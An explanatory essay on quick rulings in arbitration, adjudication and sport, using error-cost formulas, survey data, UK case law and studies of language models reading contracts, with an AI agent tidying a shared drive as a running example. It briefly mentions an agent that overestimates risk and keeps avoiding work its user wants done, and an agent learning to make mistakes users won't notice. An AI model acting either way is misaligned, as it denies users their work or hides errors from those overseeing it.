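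Several members of the task force also thought an applicant should prove more if it wants a more intrusive order. An arbitrator can make the applicant provide security, which is money or a guarantee to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. None of the successful applicants in the first 80 cases had to provide security as a condition of the order. One arbitrator explained that security suits orders that change the existing position, such as an order to demolish something, better than orders to keep things as they are.

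Most applicants lose. Of the first 80 applications, 70 reached an order, and 23 of those orders granted all or some of what the applicant wanted, a success rate of about a third. ICC (2026) reports 25 orders for 2025, of which 15 dismissed the application, 6 granted it in full and 4 granted it in part. That is a success rate of 40 per cent, but 25 orders are too few to show that arbitrators have become more generous.

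These figures don't show that arbitrators demand strong proof that the applicant is right. Some applications failed on the preliminary points described in the previous section, and an applicant with an excellent case can still lose if a later award would fully repair the harm.

### Comparing the two possible mistakes

The ICC's criteria don't settle what an arbitrator should do when an applicant has a fairly weak case but faces severe harm. Courts have the same difficulty with interim injunctions. In 1978 the American legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges try to minimise the irreparable loss that a mistaken temporary order could cause. The American judge Richard Posner turned this idea into a formula in 1986, when he decided an appeal over a temporary order that stopped a maker of surgical staplers from dropping its distributor.

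The formula needs three estimates. P is the chance that the applicant will turn out to be right. A is the harm to the applicant if the arbitrator wrongly refuses the order, and B is the harm to the other side if the arbitrator wrongly grants it. A and B include only harm that the final decision can't repair.

Refusing the order is a mistake only if the applicant is right, so the expected harm of refusing is P × A. Granting it is a mistake only if the applicant is wrong, which has a chance of 1 − P, so the expected harm of granting is (1 − P) × B. The arbitrator should grant the order if refusing has the higher expected harm:

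P × A > (1 − P) × B

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the terms with P to the left gives P × (A + B) > B. The arbitrator should therefore grant the order if P is higher than the break-even value, B ÷ (A + B).

Suppose a contractor is building a pumping station and its bank has given the employer a bond, a promise to pay 10 million if the contractor defaults. The contractor misses the completion date after a flood, and the contract is unclear about whether a flood extends the date. The employer treats the delay as a default and prepares to call the bond (demand the money from the bank). The contractor asks an emergency arbitrator to stop the call. After reading the papers, the arbitrator thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the contractor's reading is right.

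The tribunal can order whoever wrongly holds the 10 million to hand it over, so the harm that counts is the loss that can't be recovered. If the employer wrongly calls the bond, the bank may cut the contractor's credit and the contractor may lose other projects, at an unrecoverable cost of 8 million. If the arbitrator wrongly stops the call, the employer has to borrow to finish the work, at an unrecoverable cost of 2 million.

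The expected harm of refusing the order is 0.4 × 8 million, or 3.2 million. The expected harm of granting it is 0.6 × 2 million, or 1.2 million. The arbitrator should therefore stop the call, even though the contractor is probably wrong about the flood. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ (8 + 2), so the order is justified if the contractor has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right.

If both mistakes would do equal harm, the break-even value would be 50 per cent, and the formula would favour whoever was more likely to be right. The more unequal the harms are, the less likely a reading can be and still be chosen.

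The formula also helps explain some of what emergency arbitrators do. A more intrusive order generally has a larger B and so a higher break-even value, so it makes sense to ask for more proof. Security lowers both. If the contractor guaranteed 1.5 million of the employer's possible loss, B would fall to 0.5 million and the break-even value to about 6 per cent. In the aggravation case, the order would have done little lasting harm to the other side, so a modest chance of success could justify it.

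But few arbitrators appear to reason by multiplication, and some legal tests don't allow it. The 2006 version of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes, sets separate conditions for most temporary measures. The applicant must have a reasonable possibility of success. It must also face harm that damages wouldn't adequately repair and that substantially outweighs the likely harm to the other side.

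The contractor could probably satisfy both conditions. An applicant with a 70 per cent chance of success would fail the Model Law's test if it faced harm of 3 million and the other side faced 4 million, because its harm doesn't outweigh the other side's. The formula would still favour that applicant, by 2.1 million to 1.2 million. A tribunal applying the Model Law would also refuse an applicant with almost no case, however much harm it faced.

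### Deciding who is right

The emergency arbitrator can help a party who is probably wrong, because the order leaves the underlying dispute open. An adjudicator can't do this. When asked whether the flood extended the completion date, the adjudicator has to choose the better reading of the contract and decide what is more likely than not on disputed facts, such as how long the site was under water. A contractor whose reading is less convincing loses, even if losing would hurt it four times as much as it would hurt the employer.

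A dispute board has the same kind of task when it makes a formal decision. HKA lists typical questions, such as whether there are defects, who is responsible for them and how to value them. An answer may be expensive for one party, but that isn't a reason to answer differently.

Adjudicators ignore the cost of mistakes even though their decisions take effect at once. In a payment dispute, however, the two possible mistakes often cost similar amounts. Wrongly making an employer pay a million takes about as much from the employer as wrongly refusing the payment takes from the builder, so the formula also favours the more likely answer. The costs are less equal if the builder will go bankrupt without the money. Parliament dealt with that danger by giving builders a fast decision, rather than by asking adjudicators to favour them.

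A referee must also decide what happened, not which mistake would do less damage to the match. A team losing 1–0 in a cup final doesn't get a penalty just because it needs a goal. But some sports have a general convention that reflects which mistake does more harm. Cricket umpires traditionally give the batter the benefit of the doubt, because a batter wrongly given out can't bat again in that innings, while a bowler wrongly denied a wicket can bowl another ball. The umpire therefore needs to be more than barely convinced before giving the batter out. Because the convention covers every batter, the umpire doesn't have to estimate how many runs this one would have scored.

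### Objections to the formula

Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, objected to reducing a complex area of law to a simple formula. The inputs in the bond example are guesses, because no arbitrator can know that the contractor has a 40 per cent chance or would lose exactly 8 million. Writing these guesses as numbers could make them seem more precise than they are.

But the arbitrator doesn't need exact numbers. At a 40 per cent chance of success, the order is justified as long as the harm to the contractor is more than one and a half times the harm to the employer. If the employer's loss is still 2 million, the contractor's only has to exceed 3 million. An arbitrator who knows only that one harm is several times larger than the other can still use the formula. If the estimates are close to break-even, the formula offers little help, but an intuitive judgment would be equally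 fragile.

A harder problem is that both parties have reasons to exaggerate the harm they face. The contractor will predict ruin, and the employer will describe an urgent need for cash. The arbitrator can ask for evidence, such as a bank letter about the contractor's credit, but it may be as thin as the evidence about the contract.

Harm can also be self-inflicted. If a contractor has spent its reserves on dividends, a call on the bond will hurt it more, and a simple comparison would reward it for being careless. Some ICC arbitrators guarded against this by asking whether the applicant had helped to create the urgency. In the formula, the arbitrator could exclude from A any harm that the applicant could easily have avoided.

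Others object that the formula treats rights as costs. The employer in the example is probably entitled to the money now, but has to wait because the contractor is more fragile. One reply is that the employer will still get the money if the tribunal agrees with it. That reply works only if the order is temporary, which is why the rule against prejudgment matters. It is less convincing if the arbitration lasts three years and the employer needs the money this winter.

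The objection is strongest when the contract has already settled who should hold the money during a dispute. Many bonds are payable on demand, whether or not the contractor has defaulted. English courts normally stop payment on such a bond only if there is clear evidence of fraud, because the employer bargained to be paid before any dispute is resolved. One ICC arbitrator reasoned similarly about urgency, holding that a party can't override the negotiated terms by relying on circumstances it knew about when it signed the contract, since it could have asked for protection then.

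The formula is best used only for what the contract leaves open. If the bond is clearly payable on demand, the contract already settles who holds the money for now, and the contractor should lose even though 3.2 million is more than 1.2 million. In the pumping station example, the employer can call the bond only after a default, and the contract doesn't settle whether there has been one. The arbitrator has to put the risk of a mistake on somebody, and can reasonably put it where it will do less damage.

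The formula also compares only two choices, while an arbitrator may have more. In two of the ICC's first 80 cases, the arbitrator ordered a party to pay money into escrow, an account that a neutral person holds until the dispute is over. The same reasoning works if the arbitrator estimates the expected harm of each possible order and chooses the order with the least.

### Which decision an agent makes

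An AI agent can face either kind of decision, depending on what the user asks for. Suppose the employee with the shared drive asks the agent which projects count as old under the office's filing policy. She wants the most likely reading, as she would from an adjudicator. The agent shouldn't call a project current just because deleting it would be risky. It can say the project is probably old and add that she should check it before deleting anything.

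If she tells the agent to clear the old projects away, it has to choose an action, so the harm a mistake could do matters. An agent that moves a folder to a recoverable store when she probably wanted it deleted is deciding as the emergency arbitrator did about the bond. It doesn't have to believe that the folder is current. In the guidance described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic also ask models to consider the stakes, which points them towards this kind of decision when they act.

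For many tasks, the two approaches lead to the same choice. An employee who asks an agent to sort 30 invoices may mean by date or by customer. A wrong guess takes a few seconds to correct, so the agent should choose the likelier meaning and carry on.

An emergency arbitrator can more easily justify choosing the reading that would do less harm if wrong than an agent can, because a tribunal can later decide who was right. The employee can review the agent's choice only if she knows it made one. So when the agent reports what it moved, it should also say what it thought she probably meant.

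The arbitrator also hears from both sides about harm, while the agent often has only its own estimate. An agent that overestimates risk could keep avoiding things its user clearly wants done, and she would have the same complaint as an employer with an on-demand bond. If she says "delete the 2019 tender folder, I have a copy", she has dealt with the risk herself, and the agent shouldn't reopen her decision by imagining a larger loss. It should compare harms only on points she has left open.

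The agent gathers evidence more like an adjudicator than an emergency arbitrator, because it can investigate. It may be able to open the folder, read the last progress note and check when someone last used the drawings. These checks take seconds, so the agent should usually make them before it estimates any probabilities. They can show whether the office still uses the folder, but may not show what the employee meant by "old".

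## How much accuracy is lost to speed

An agent that looks inside a folder before moving it spends a few extra seconds and is less likely to make a mistake. People who rule on disputes also trade time for accuracy, but over days and weeks. Records and surveys show fairly well how long quick rulings take in arbitration and construction. Error rates are much harder to find, except in sport, where a camera can often show what happened.

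### How long quick rulings really take

According to the ICC, emergency arbitrators met its 15-day limit in 33 of their first 70 orders, and only three of those were early. Another 32 orders came between day 16 and day 19. The remaining five took longer, with the President's permission, and the slowest took 30 days. More than half the orders were late, but 93 per cent came no more than four days after the deadline.

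The ICC attributes the longest delays mainly to hearing schedules that the parties had agreed. Another cause was a request to suspend a hearing after one side had at first disobeyed a preliminary order. In a very small number of cases, the arbitrator needed more time because the parties brought witness evidence. At least some of the extra days therefore allowed a fuller hearing.

UK adjudicators overrun more often. For *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Godhe (2024) surveyed 10 nominating bodies and 166 people who work in adjudication, nearly half of them quantity surveyors. When asked how long a case typically took from referral to decision, 158 people answered.

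| Typical length | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Within 28 days | 16% |
| 29 to 42 days | 48% |
| 43 to 75 days | 32% |
| 76 to 90 days | 2% |
| 91 to 120 days | 1% |
| More than 120 days | 1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the answers fall within 42 days, the longest the referring party can allow without the other side's consent. For the other 36 per cent, both sides must have agreed to wait longer.

Respondents gave their impressions of a typical case rather than day counts from actual cases. The survey went out through professional networks, and 77 per cent of respondents had taken part in at least 11 adjudications, so its results are less informative about firms that use adjudication once. Even so, few experienced users seem to consider 28 days normal.

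Sixty per cent of respondents said a case's complexity most affected its length, and 24 per cent said the parties' behaviour did. One London quantity surveyor complained that no adjudicator seemed able to finish in 28 days. The surveyor thought adjudicators were too busy, or feared that a party refused more time would later claim the procedure was unfair. If the second explanation is right, some of the delay protects the decision from a legal challenge without making it more accurate.

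The adjudicator also works on the case for only a small part of the 28 days. Nazzini and Godhe compared the median total fee, between £12,001 and £14,000, with the median hourly rate, between £301 and £350. This suggests that an adjudicator typically spends 34 to 47 hours on a case, or about one working week. The estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different kinds of cases, but it suggests that the adjudicator spends most of the period waiting for the parties' submissions and replies. An extra fortnight may give the parties more time without giving the adjudicator much more time to think.

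### What officials get wrong when a camera can check

Speed can cause two kinds of mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a folder's date of 2024 as 2014. This is a mistake of perception, and a second look will correct it. If the agent reads the date correctly but wrongly takes "old" to mean unchanged for a year, it has made a mistake of interpretation. Looking at the date again won't help, because the agent needs to know what the employee meant by "old".

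Sport has the best data on mistakes of perception. In 2021 Jochim Spitz and colleagues published a study of video review in 2,195 football matches across 13 countries. Video officials can intervene only in a few important decisions, such as goals, penalties and red cards. Referees' initial decisions were right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent after video review, so review removed nearly four-fifths of the errors. Half of the checks took 22 seconds or less.

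The video official has several camera angles as well as more time, while the referee had one view from the pitch, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference in their accuracy. A referee who spent 22 seconds thinking about that one view would probably improve much less.

The baseball umpire behind the batter has an even narrower task, which is to decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. Cameras track nearly every pitch, so researchers can compare the call with the ball's path. Mark Williams of Boston University counted 34,294 wrong calls in the 2018 major league season, which is about 14 per game, or roughly one call in eleven.

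Etan Green and David Daniels studied pitch-tracking data and found that umpires seemed to avoid the call that would end a batter's turn. A batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls, which are pitches outside the strike zone. For pitches in the same place, umpires were less likely to call a strike when the batter already had two, and less likely to call a ball when the batter already had three.

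Umpires may lean this way out of timidity, or because it makes their calls more accurate. A pitcher with two strikes often aims outside the zone to tempt the batter, and a pitcher who has thrown three balls usually aims inside it. An umpire who didn't see the pitch clearly can improve the odds of a correct call by going with what pitchers usually do. Green and Daniels later found that umpires do use expectations like these, so it is hard to tell from the calls alone how much of the pattern comes from a wish to avoid decisive rulings.

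The chance of being corrected also affects how officials decide. In a 2024 paper, David Almog and colleagues compared tennis umpires' calls before and after the introduction of reviews by Hawk-Eye, an electronic system that tracks the ball. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall under review, but they also called more balls in. As a result, they wrongly called fewer balls out but missed more balls that were out. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and a review exposes the mistake in front of the crowd. The researchers estimated that umpires cared 37 per cent more about this kind of mistake under review.

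Similarly, an AI agent may learn to make mistakes that users don't notice if its developer penalises only the mistakes that users report. An employee will soon complain about a missing folder, but may never notice that the agent left 40 old ones on the drive.

Most of these studies are about where a ball was. Fouls require more interpretation, because the referee has to decide whether a tackle was careless or dangerous. In a 2018 experiment, Spitz and colleagues showed 88 elite referees clips of tackles at normal speed or in slow motion. The referees correctly identified fouls about six times in ten at either speed. But they gave harsher punishments in slow motion, perhaps because the player seemed to have more time to pull out of the tackle.

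The experiment probably used harder tackles than a referee usually sees, so its error rate doesn't apply to a whole match. But it does show that a slower look can change a judgment without making it better. Experts decided the "right" answers, because no instrument can measure whether a tackle was careless.

### Why nobody can score an adjudicator

An adjudicator may have to decide whether a flood extends a completion date when the contract doesn't say. That decision can't be checked against video, as a sports referee's call often can. A judge or arbitrator might later decide the same question after a full hearing, but most disputes never get that far, so estimates of how often adjudicators are wrong have to rely on indirect evidence.

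The low rate of complaints about adjudicators is weak evidence that their decisions are right. Nazzini and Godhe report that the seven nominating bodies with a formal complaints procedure received 12 complaints in the year to April 2024, against 2,226 referrals. The bodies had upheld one, and another was still pending. The two bodies that received complaints accept complaints that a decision was incorrect, as well as complaints about unfairness, conflicts of interest and fees. But the usual sanction is to suspend the adjudicator or remove them from the body's list, so a builder who has wrongly lost £200,000 has little to gain by complaining.

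Another sign is how often the losing party takes the dispute further. Of 164 respondents, 52 per cent said none of their adjudicated disputes had gone to court or arbitration in the past year. A further 18 per cent put the share below 5 per cent, and only 2 per cent put it above half. Nazzini and Godhe take this to suggest that parties usually comply.

An answer of "none" is weak evidence that adjudicated disputes rarely go further, because about half of respondents took part in only one to five adjudications that year. If 10 per cent of adjudicated disputes went further, someone involved in three adjudications would still have about a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing none go further. The survey also covers a single year, and a party may wait longer than that before going to court.

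Parties also accept decisions they believe are wrong. Suppose an adjudicator refuses a contractor £200,000, and the contractor thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the money in arbitration. The claim is worth £140,000 on average. If arbitration would cost £150,000 that the contractor can't recover, it should give up even though it is probably right, and the dispute then counts as resolved.

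Reversal rates don't reliably measure how often adjudicators are wrong, because the losing party chooses which decisions to reopen. Suppose adjudicators make 100 decisions and 20 are wrong. The losers take five of the wrong decisions and two of the right ones to arbitration, and the arbitrators decide all seven correctly. They reverse 5 per cent of all the decisions and 71 per cent of those reopened, while the true error rate is 20 per cent.

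A later decision can also differ from an earlier one without either being wrong. The most common type of adjudication in the 2024 survey, named by 63 per cent of respondents, was the "smash-and-grab" claim. An employer who wants to pay less than a builder has claimed must give notice by a deadline. If the employer misses it, the builder can claim the full sum in adjudication, whatever the work was worth. The employer must pay, but can then start another adjudication about the true value. If the second adjudicator arrives at a lower figure, the first may still have been right, because the first adjudication was about whether the employer gave notice in time, not what the work was worth.

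Advocates of dispute boards often claim that boards resolve about 99 per cent of the disputes they receive. "Resolved" usually means that the dispute didn't go on to arbitration or court. As with adjudication, the parties may have accepted a poor decision because fighting it would cost too much, or because they had two more years of work to do together. The figure also depends on which projects the advocates count. At Hong Kong's airport, it would be six out of seven. Even a reliable figure of 99 per cent would show that parties stop fighting after a board rules, which is valuable on a building site, but not that the board was right.

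Researchers could learn more by giving the same case file to 20 adjudicators and counting how many reached the same result. That would be expensive because each adjudicator would need about a week, but the same experiment costs very little with AI models.

### How consistently AI models read the same words

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 138 short insurance disputes. In one of them, a home insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. The policyholder is a sculptor who fills her bath with paint to dip her work in. The bath cracks, and the paint leaks through the floor and damages the walls. The question for the model is whether an ordinary English speaker would think the policy covers her.

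Fifteen models each answered nine versions of a question about each of 138 disputes. They had to say, for example, whether the person was covered, whether they agreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. All nine versions were about the same policy and the same accident, so a consistent reader would reach the same result each time. The models did so in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

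That result makes the models look worse than they were, because a single different answer out of nine counted as a failure. One version asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the group, reached the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four versions that caused the most trouble, the models were fully consistent only a third of the time.

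Inconsistent answers also set a minimum error rate. If seven of a model's nine answers to a dispute are "covered" and two are "not covered", at least two are wrong, whichever result is right. Assuming each dispute has one right result, adding up the minority answers across all disputes shows that at least 220 of GPT-4's 1,242 answers (about 18 per cent) were wrong. The true rate could be higher, since a model can also be consistently wrong.

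Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of people who had judged the same disputes in an earlier study, about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4 did best with the plain yes-or-no question. After the researchers chose the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers, it predicted the majority view in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61 per cent. In the leaking paint case, GPT-4 strongly favoured the sculptor, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered her.

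We can draw only limited conclusions about current agents from this test. The models are old, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The researchers took each model's judgment from the first word of its answer, so the test measured snap judgments made without prior reasoning, like a referee's call after one look. The people in the earlier study also didn't answer all nine versions, so we can't tell whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

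Different models can also disagree about the same rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned principles from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 56 short rules. One required responses to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five AI models then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on equality and one on acting solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 per cent of the conversations.

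This measure is also strict, because a single dissenter among the five models counts as a split. If each model independently has an 87 per cent chance of saying that a response complies, the chance that all five agree is 0.87⁵ + 0.13⁵, or almost exactly 50 per cent, so the panel would split in about half of the conversations. Some disagreement may also come from rules that hardly apply. For example, it isn't obvious how advice on a spreadsheet formula could show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

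The researchers then tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, with and without instructions on how to read a rule. The 12 instructions included one to read the rule narrowly by its text and one to read it broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 bits if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. For all five rules, average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

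An office could use the same method and tell every agent that "old" means unchanged for a year. The agents would agree much more often, but they would also all delete the signed contracts that people open every week and never edit. Telling agents how to read a rule makes the results more accurate only if that reading is correct.

### Predicting what the parties wrote

Accuracy is hard to measure because contract gaps don't normally come with a right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 draft, the American law professors Arbel and Hoffman took real signed contracts and hid a term from each. They then described a dispute that the hidden term would settle and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. The parties had written that term themselves, so the researchers could check the answers against it.

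One of the three contracts in the main experiment was between a bottle maker and a tea company. In the invented dispute, the tea company said it expected to need an extra truckload of bottles for a marketing campaign, then refused to take them after the bottle maker had produced them. The hidden term let the bottle maker charge for stock it had made because of a forecast. The other two contracts involved a rapper's cancelled show and an injured worker who settled his claim without telling his lawyers.

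| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | Nearly 60% |
| Six AI models | 88% |

The models' scores ranged from 70 per cent for GLM 5.1 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Lawyers scored slightly higher than the public, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they did much worse on the bottle contract. *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman's summary of the research, gives the scores on that contract as 37.5 per cent for lawyers and 61.6 per cent for the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is common in supply contracts but not what these two companies had agreed.

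The models might have relied on the same kind of general knowledge. To find out, the researchers told them that someone had forgotten to attach the contract, and gave them only its title, the dispute and the four options. Accuracy fell from 88 to 68 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models beat chance by 63 points with the contract and 43 without it. About two-thirds of their margin over chance therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually say. The exception was the rapper's contract, on which the models did little better than chance without the text because its terms were unusual.

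In another test, the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side but kept the same questions and answers. The share of answers that matched the original term fell to 60 per cent. Hoffman takes this as evidence that the models were reading the text, which seems right. But the result also means that the models, which the draft calls "excessively obstinate", often stuck to the original answer when the rest of the contract pointed the other way.

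Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the American financial regulator in 2025 or 2026. The models got 87 per cent right. They did best on standard documents such as promissory notes, at 98 per cent, and worst on terms about who compensates whom for losses, at 61 per cent. They were right 94 per cent of the time when the hidden term followed the usual legal or market rule, but 60 per cent when it departed from that rule. An AI model decided which terms were usual, so the split is approximate. The researchers didn't give these contracts to lawyers, so we don't know whether people would have handled the unusual terms better.

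The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and 15 contracts accounted for about three-quarters of all the errors. If the models had erred independently at the average rate, the chance of all six missing a particular contract would have been about one in 250,000. A company that uses a second model to check the first one's reading gets much less protection than it would expect from their individual accuracy figures, because the second model will probably make the same assumptions about what is normal.

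A model can also get the main point right and the consequence wrong. In 84 runs, a model correctly said that the tea company had to pay for the bottles. When the researchers then asked what price the bottle maker could charge, all 84 gave the wrong answer. In 81 of them, the model chose the price printed near the start of the contract, although the hidden term set a different one. Across the three contracts, the models got both questions right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the human readers. The agent with the shared drive could make the same kind of mistake by correctly deciding that a folder is old but deleting it when the employee wanted it archived.

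These results call for caution because the parties had agreed on the hidden terms, and other parts of the contract sometimes gave hints. The rapper's contract, for instance, said elsewhere that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A real gap may leave no such hints. If the parties left a point out because they couldn't agree on it, there is no shared intention to recover, as Arbel and Hoffman accept. Picking the right answer from four options is also easier than thinking of it.

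Still, speed alone doesn't seem to make an AI system a poor reader. A model can read a contract in seconds, and these models beat lawyers with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The lack of surrounding text may matter more. A contract gives the reader pages of evidence about what the parties wanted, while the employee's instruction about the shared drive is one sentence long. So the agent is closer to the models that had no contract and relied on what is usual. They did well if the parties had made a normal deal and badly if they hadn't. If "old" has a special meaning in this office, the agent is likely to miss it.

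### Whether more thinking helps

Many AI models now work through a problem at length before they answer. This has made them much better at mathematics and programming, so it might help with unclear instructions too.

In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions are ones a careful reader wouldn't answer outright, because they leave out a necessary detail, for example, or rest on a false assumption. Training models to reason made them 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer such questions. One plausible explanation is that this training rewards a model for reaching an answer, so the model learns to fill in whatever is missing.

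The models in that test are more than a year old, and developers may have reduced the problem since. The test measured whether a model detected that it shouldn't answer. Once a model has detected a gap, longer reasoning might still help it choose a better reading, for example by comparing the possible meanings or considering that people sometimes keep folders they never edit.

Thinking can only use information the model already has. Football's video officials had new camera angles as well as more time, and the models did far better on the rapper's contract once they could read it. If the agent has ten minutes to spare before the backup, it should use them to gather more information, because ten more minutes of thinking about the word "old" would probably lead it back to the usual meaning.

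## Making a quick ruling binding before it is tested

Quick rulings are sometimes wrong, and the losing party will usually believe that theirs is. An employer who loses £200,000 to a builder in an adjudication would rather keep the money until a court has examined the contract properly. If employers could do that, an adjudicator's decision would be little more than advice. The usual solution is to make the decision binding but not final, so that the loser has to obey it now but can seek a different result later from a court or tribunal. How well this works depends mostly on what happens when the loser refuses to comply.

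### Pay now, argue later

Section 108 of the 1996 Act makes adjudicators' decisions binding in this way, and the UK Supreme Court calls the principle "pay now, argue later". An adjudicator can't seize money, so a builder whose opponent won't pay has to ask a court for summary judgment, which a judge can give without a trial if the other side has no real defence. When the Act came into force in 1998, it was unclear whether a mistake by the adjudicator would count as a defence.

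The first case to reach a judge was *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v. Morrison Construction Ltd* (1999), heard in the Technology and Construction Court, the part of the High Court that handles building disputes. Macob, a subcontractor, claimed payment for groundworks at a shopping development in Wales. The contract documents gave two inconsistent periods for payment. The adjudicator couldn't tell what the parties had agreed, so he applied the default terms in the 1998 Scheme. Under those terms, the main contractor, Morrison, had missed the deadline for saying that it would withhold payment, so he ordered it to pay about £302,000 plus tax. Morrison objected that the adjudicator had never invited it to comment on whether the contract's own terms were inadequate. It argued that the Act did not require anyone to obey an invalid decision.

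Mr Justice Dyson ordered Morrison to pay. A loser can always allege unfairness, so if an allegation were enough to suspend payment, few losers would pay. The subcontract also barred arbitration until the main project was complete, unless Morrison chose otherwise, so Macob might otherwise have waited years for its money. Dyson acknowledged that many people would expect the adjudicator's timetable to cause injustice, but reasoned that Parliament must have known this when it set the timetable. He compared the adjudicator's decision to a planning enforcement notice, which a landowner must obey until a court cancels it, even if the landowner says the council acted in bad faith. Later judges have not gone quite so far. They refuse to enforce a decision if the loser shows that the procedure was seriously unfair.

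In 2005 the Court of Appeal took the same approach to a much larger sum, about £12.4 million for work at the naval dockyard in Plymouth. *Carillion Construction Limited -v- Devonport Royal Dockyard Ltd*, a note on the case by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, recounts the dockyard company's complaints. The company said the adjudicator had ignored both sides' arguments about how to calculate the contract's target cost and used his own method, valued defects in a way nobody had proposed, and given too few reasons. Lord Justice Chadwick rejected these complaints. He said that the need for the right answer was "subordinated to the need to have an answer quickly", and that most adjudicators are not chosen for their legal expertise. He thought that in nearly every case the loser should pay and then bring a claim to establish the true position.

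### Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen

In 2000, the Court of Appeal had already enforced an adjudicator's decision that contained an obvious mistake. Bouygues was the main contractor on a building for King's College London, and Dahl-Jensen was its mechanical subcontractor. Bouygues ended the subcontract early and brought in others to finish the work. Dahl-Jensen claimed payment for extra work and damages for wrongful termination. Bouygues claimed back more than £5 million, according to the trade magazine Building. The two companies agreed to have one adjudicator decide both claims together.

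The subcontract let Bouygues hold back 5 per cent of the price, known as the retention, until a later stage of the project. That stage had not arrived, so the payments Bouygues had already made excluded the retention. The adjudicator subtracted those payments from the full value of the subcontract, including the retention. This gave Dahl-Jensen the retention early, although neither party had asked him to release it. The table uses the rounded figures, in thousands of pounds, from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bouygues (UK) Ltd v Dahl-Jensen (UK) Ltd* (2000).

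| Item | The adjudicator's calculation | With the retention held back |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | 7,240 | 7,240 |
| Damages due to Bouygues | −647 | −647 |
| Extra work and damages due to Dahl-Jensen | +387 | +387 |
| Retention not yet due | 0 | −349 |
| Payments Bouygues had already made | −6,772 | −6,772 |
| Result | Bouygues pays 208 | Dahl-Jensen pays 141 |

The mistake reversed who owed whom. Bouygues's solicitors protested as soon as they received the decision, and Bouygues asked the adjudicator to correct it. According to Building, he replied that the calculation reflected what he had intended. Bouygues then refused to pay, and Dahl-Jensen asked the court for summary judgment.

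In the Court of Appeal, nobody defended the adjudicator's arithmetic. Bouygues argued that his decision was void because it released the retention, which he had no power to do. The court applied a test that judges already used for expert valuers: a valuation binds the parties, even if it is wrong, but only if it answers the question they asked. The parties had asked the adjudicator how much one owed the other. He had answered that question, though wrongly, so the court upheld his decision.

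This result is harsh, but if courts refused to enforce decisions with obvious mistakes, losing parties would argue that their adjudicators' mistakes were obvious, and judges would have to go through the accounts before anyone got paid. Since 2011 the Act has let adjudicators correct clerical slips, which resolves some of these cases more cheaply. That power might not have helped Bouygues, because the adjudicator denied making a slip.

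But Bouygues didn't have to pay the £208,000 immediately. The Court of Appeal suspended payment because Dahl-Jensen was in insolvent liquidation, as Building Law Monthly's *Adjudicator's decision* explains. Insolvency law required the liquidator to work out all the claims between the two companies together. If Bouygues had paid first and later proved that it was owed money, it would have had to join Dahl-Jensen's other creditors and might have recovered very little.

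### The defences that remain

A losing party can still resist payment by showing that the adjudicator lacked jurisdiction, meaning the power to decide the dispute. For example, the parties may never have had a construction contract of the kind the Act covers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a builder's separate promise to a building's later owner or tenant to perform the original contract doesn't usually count as one. Some jurisdiction arguments are very technical. In a case about piles in a tidal river in Cornwall, the losing party argued that the riverbed beyond the low-water line was not in England. The judge used the law of the sea to determine England's boundary and enforced the adjudicator's decision.

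A party can also lose a jurisdictional objection by raising it too late. In the dockyard case, the Court of Appeal agreed that adjudicators have no general power to award interest. But during the adjudication the dockyard company had argued only that no interest was due because it owed nothing. By doing so it had accepted that the adjudicator could decide the point, so it had to pay the interest.

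The other main defence is serious unfairness, which lawyers call a breach of natural justice. An adjudicator may commit such a breach by relying on a document that one side has never seen. Minor procedural faults aren't enough, because a 28-day procedure will nearly always contain some.

Nazzini and Godhe examined the 219 reported Technology and Construction Court judgments on enforcement since October 2011. The court enforced the adjudicator's decision in full in 169 cases (77 per cent), in part in seven and not at all in 43. Some losing parties resisted enforcement on more than one ground, so a case can appear in more than one row of the table.

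| Ground | Cases in which the loser raised it | Cases in which it succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of jurisdiction | 128 | 32 |
| Serious unfairness | 72 | 20 |
| Other, including fraud | 88 | 16 |

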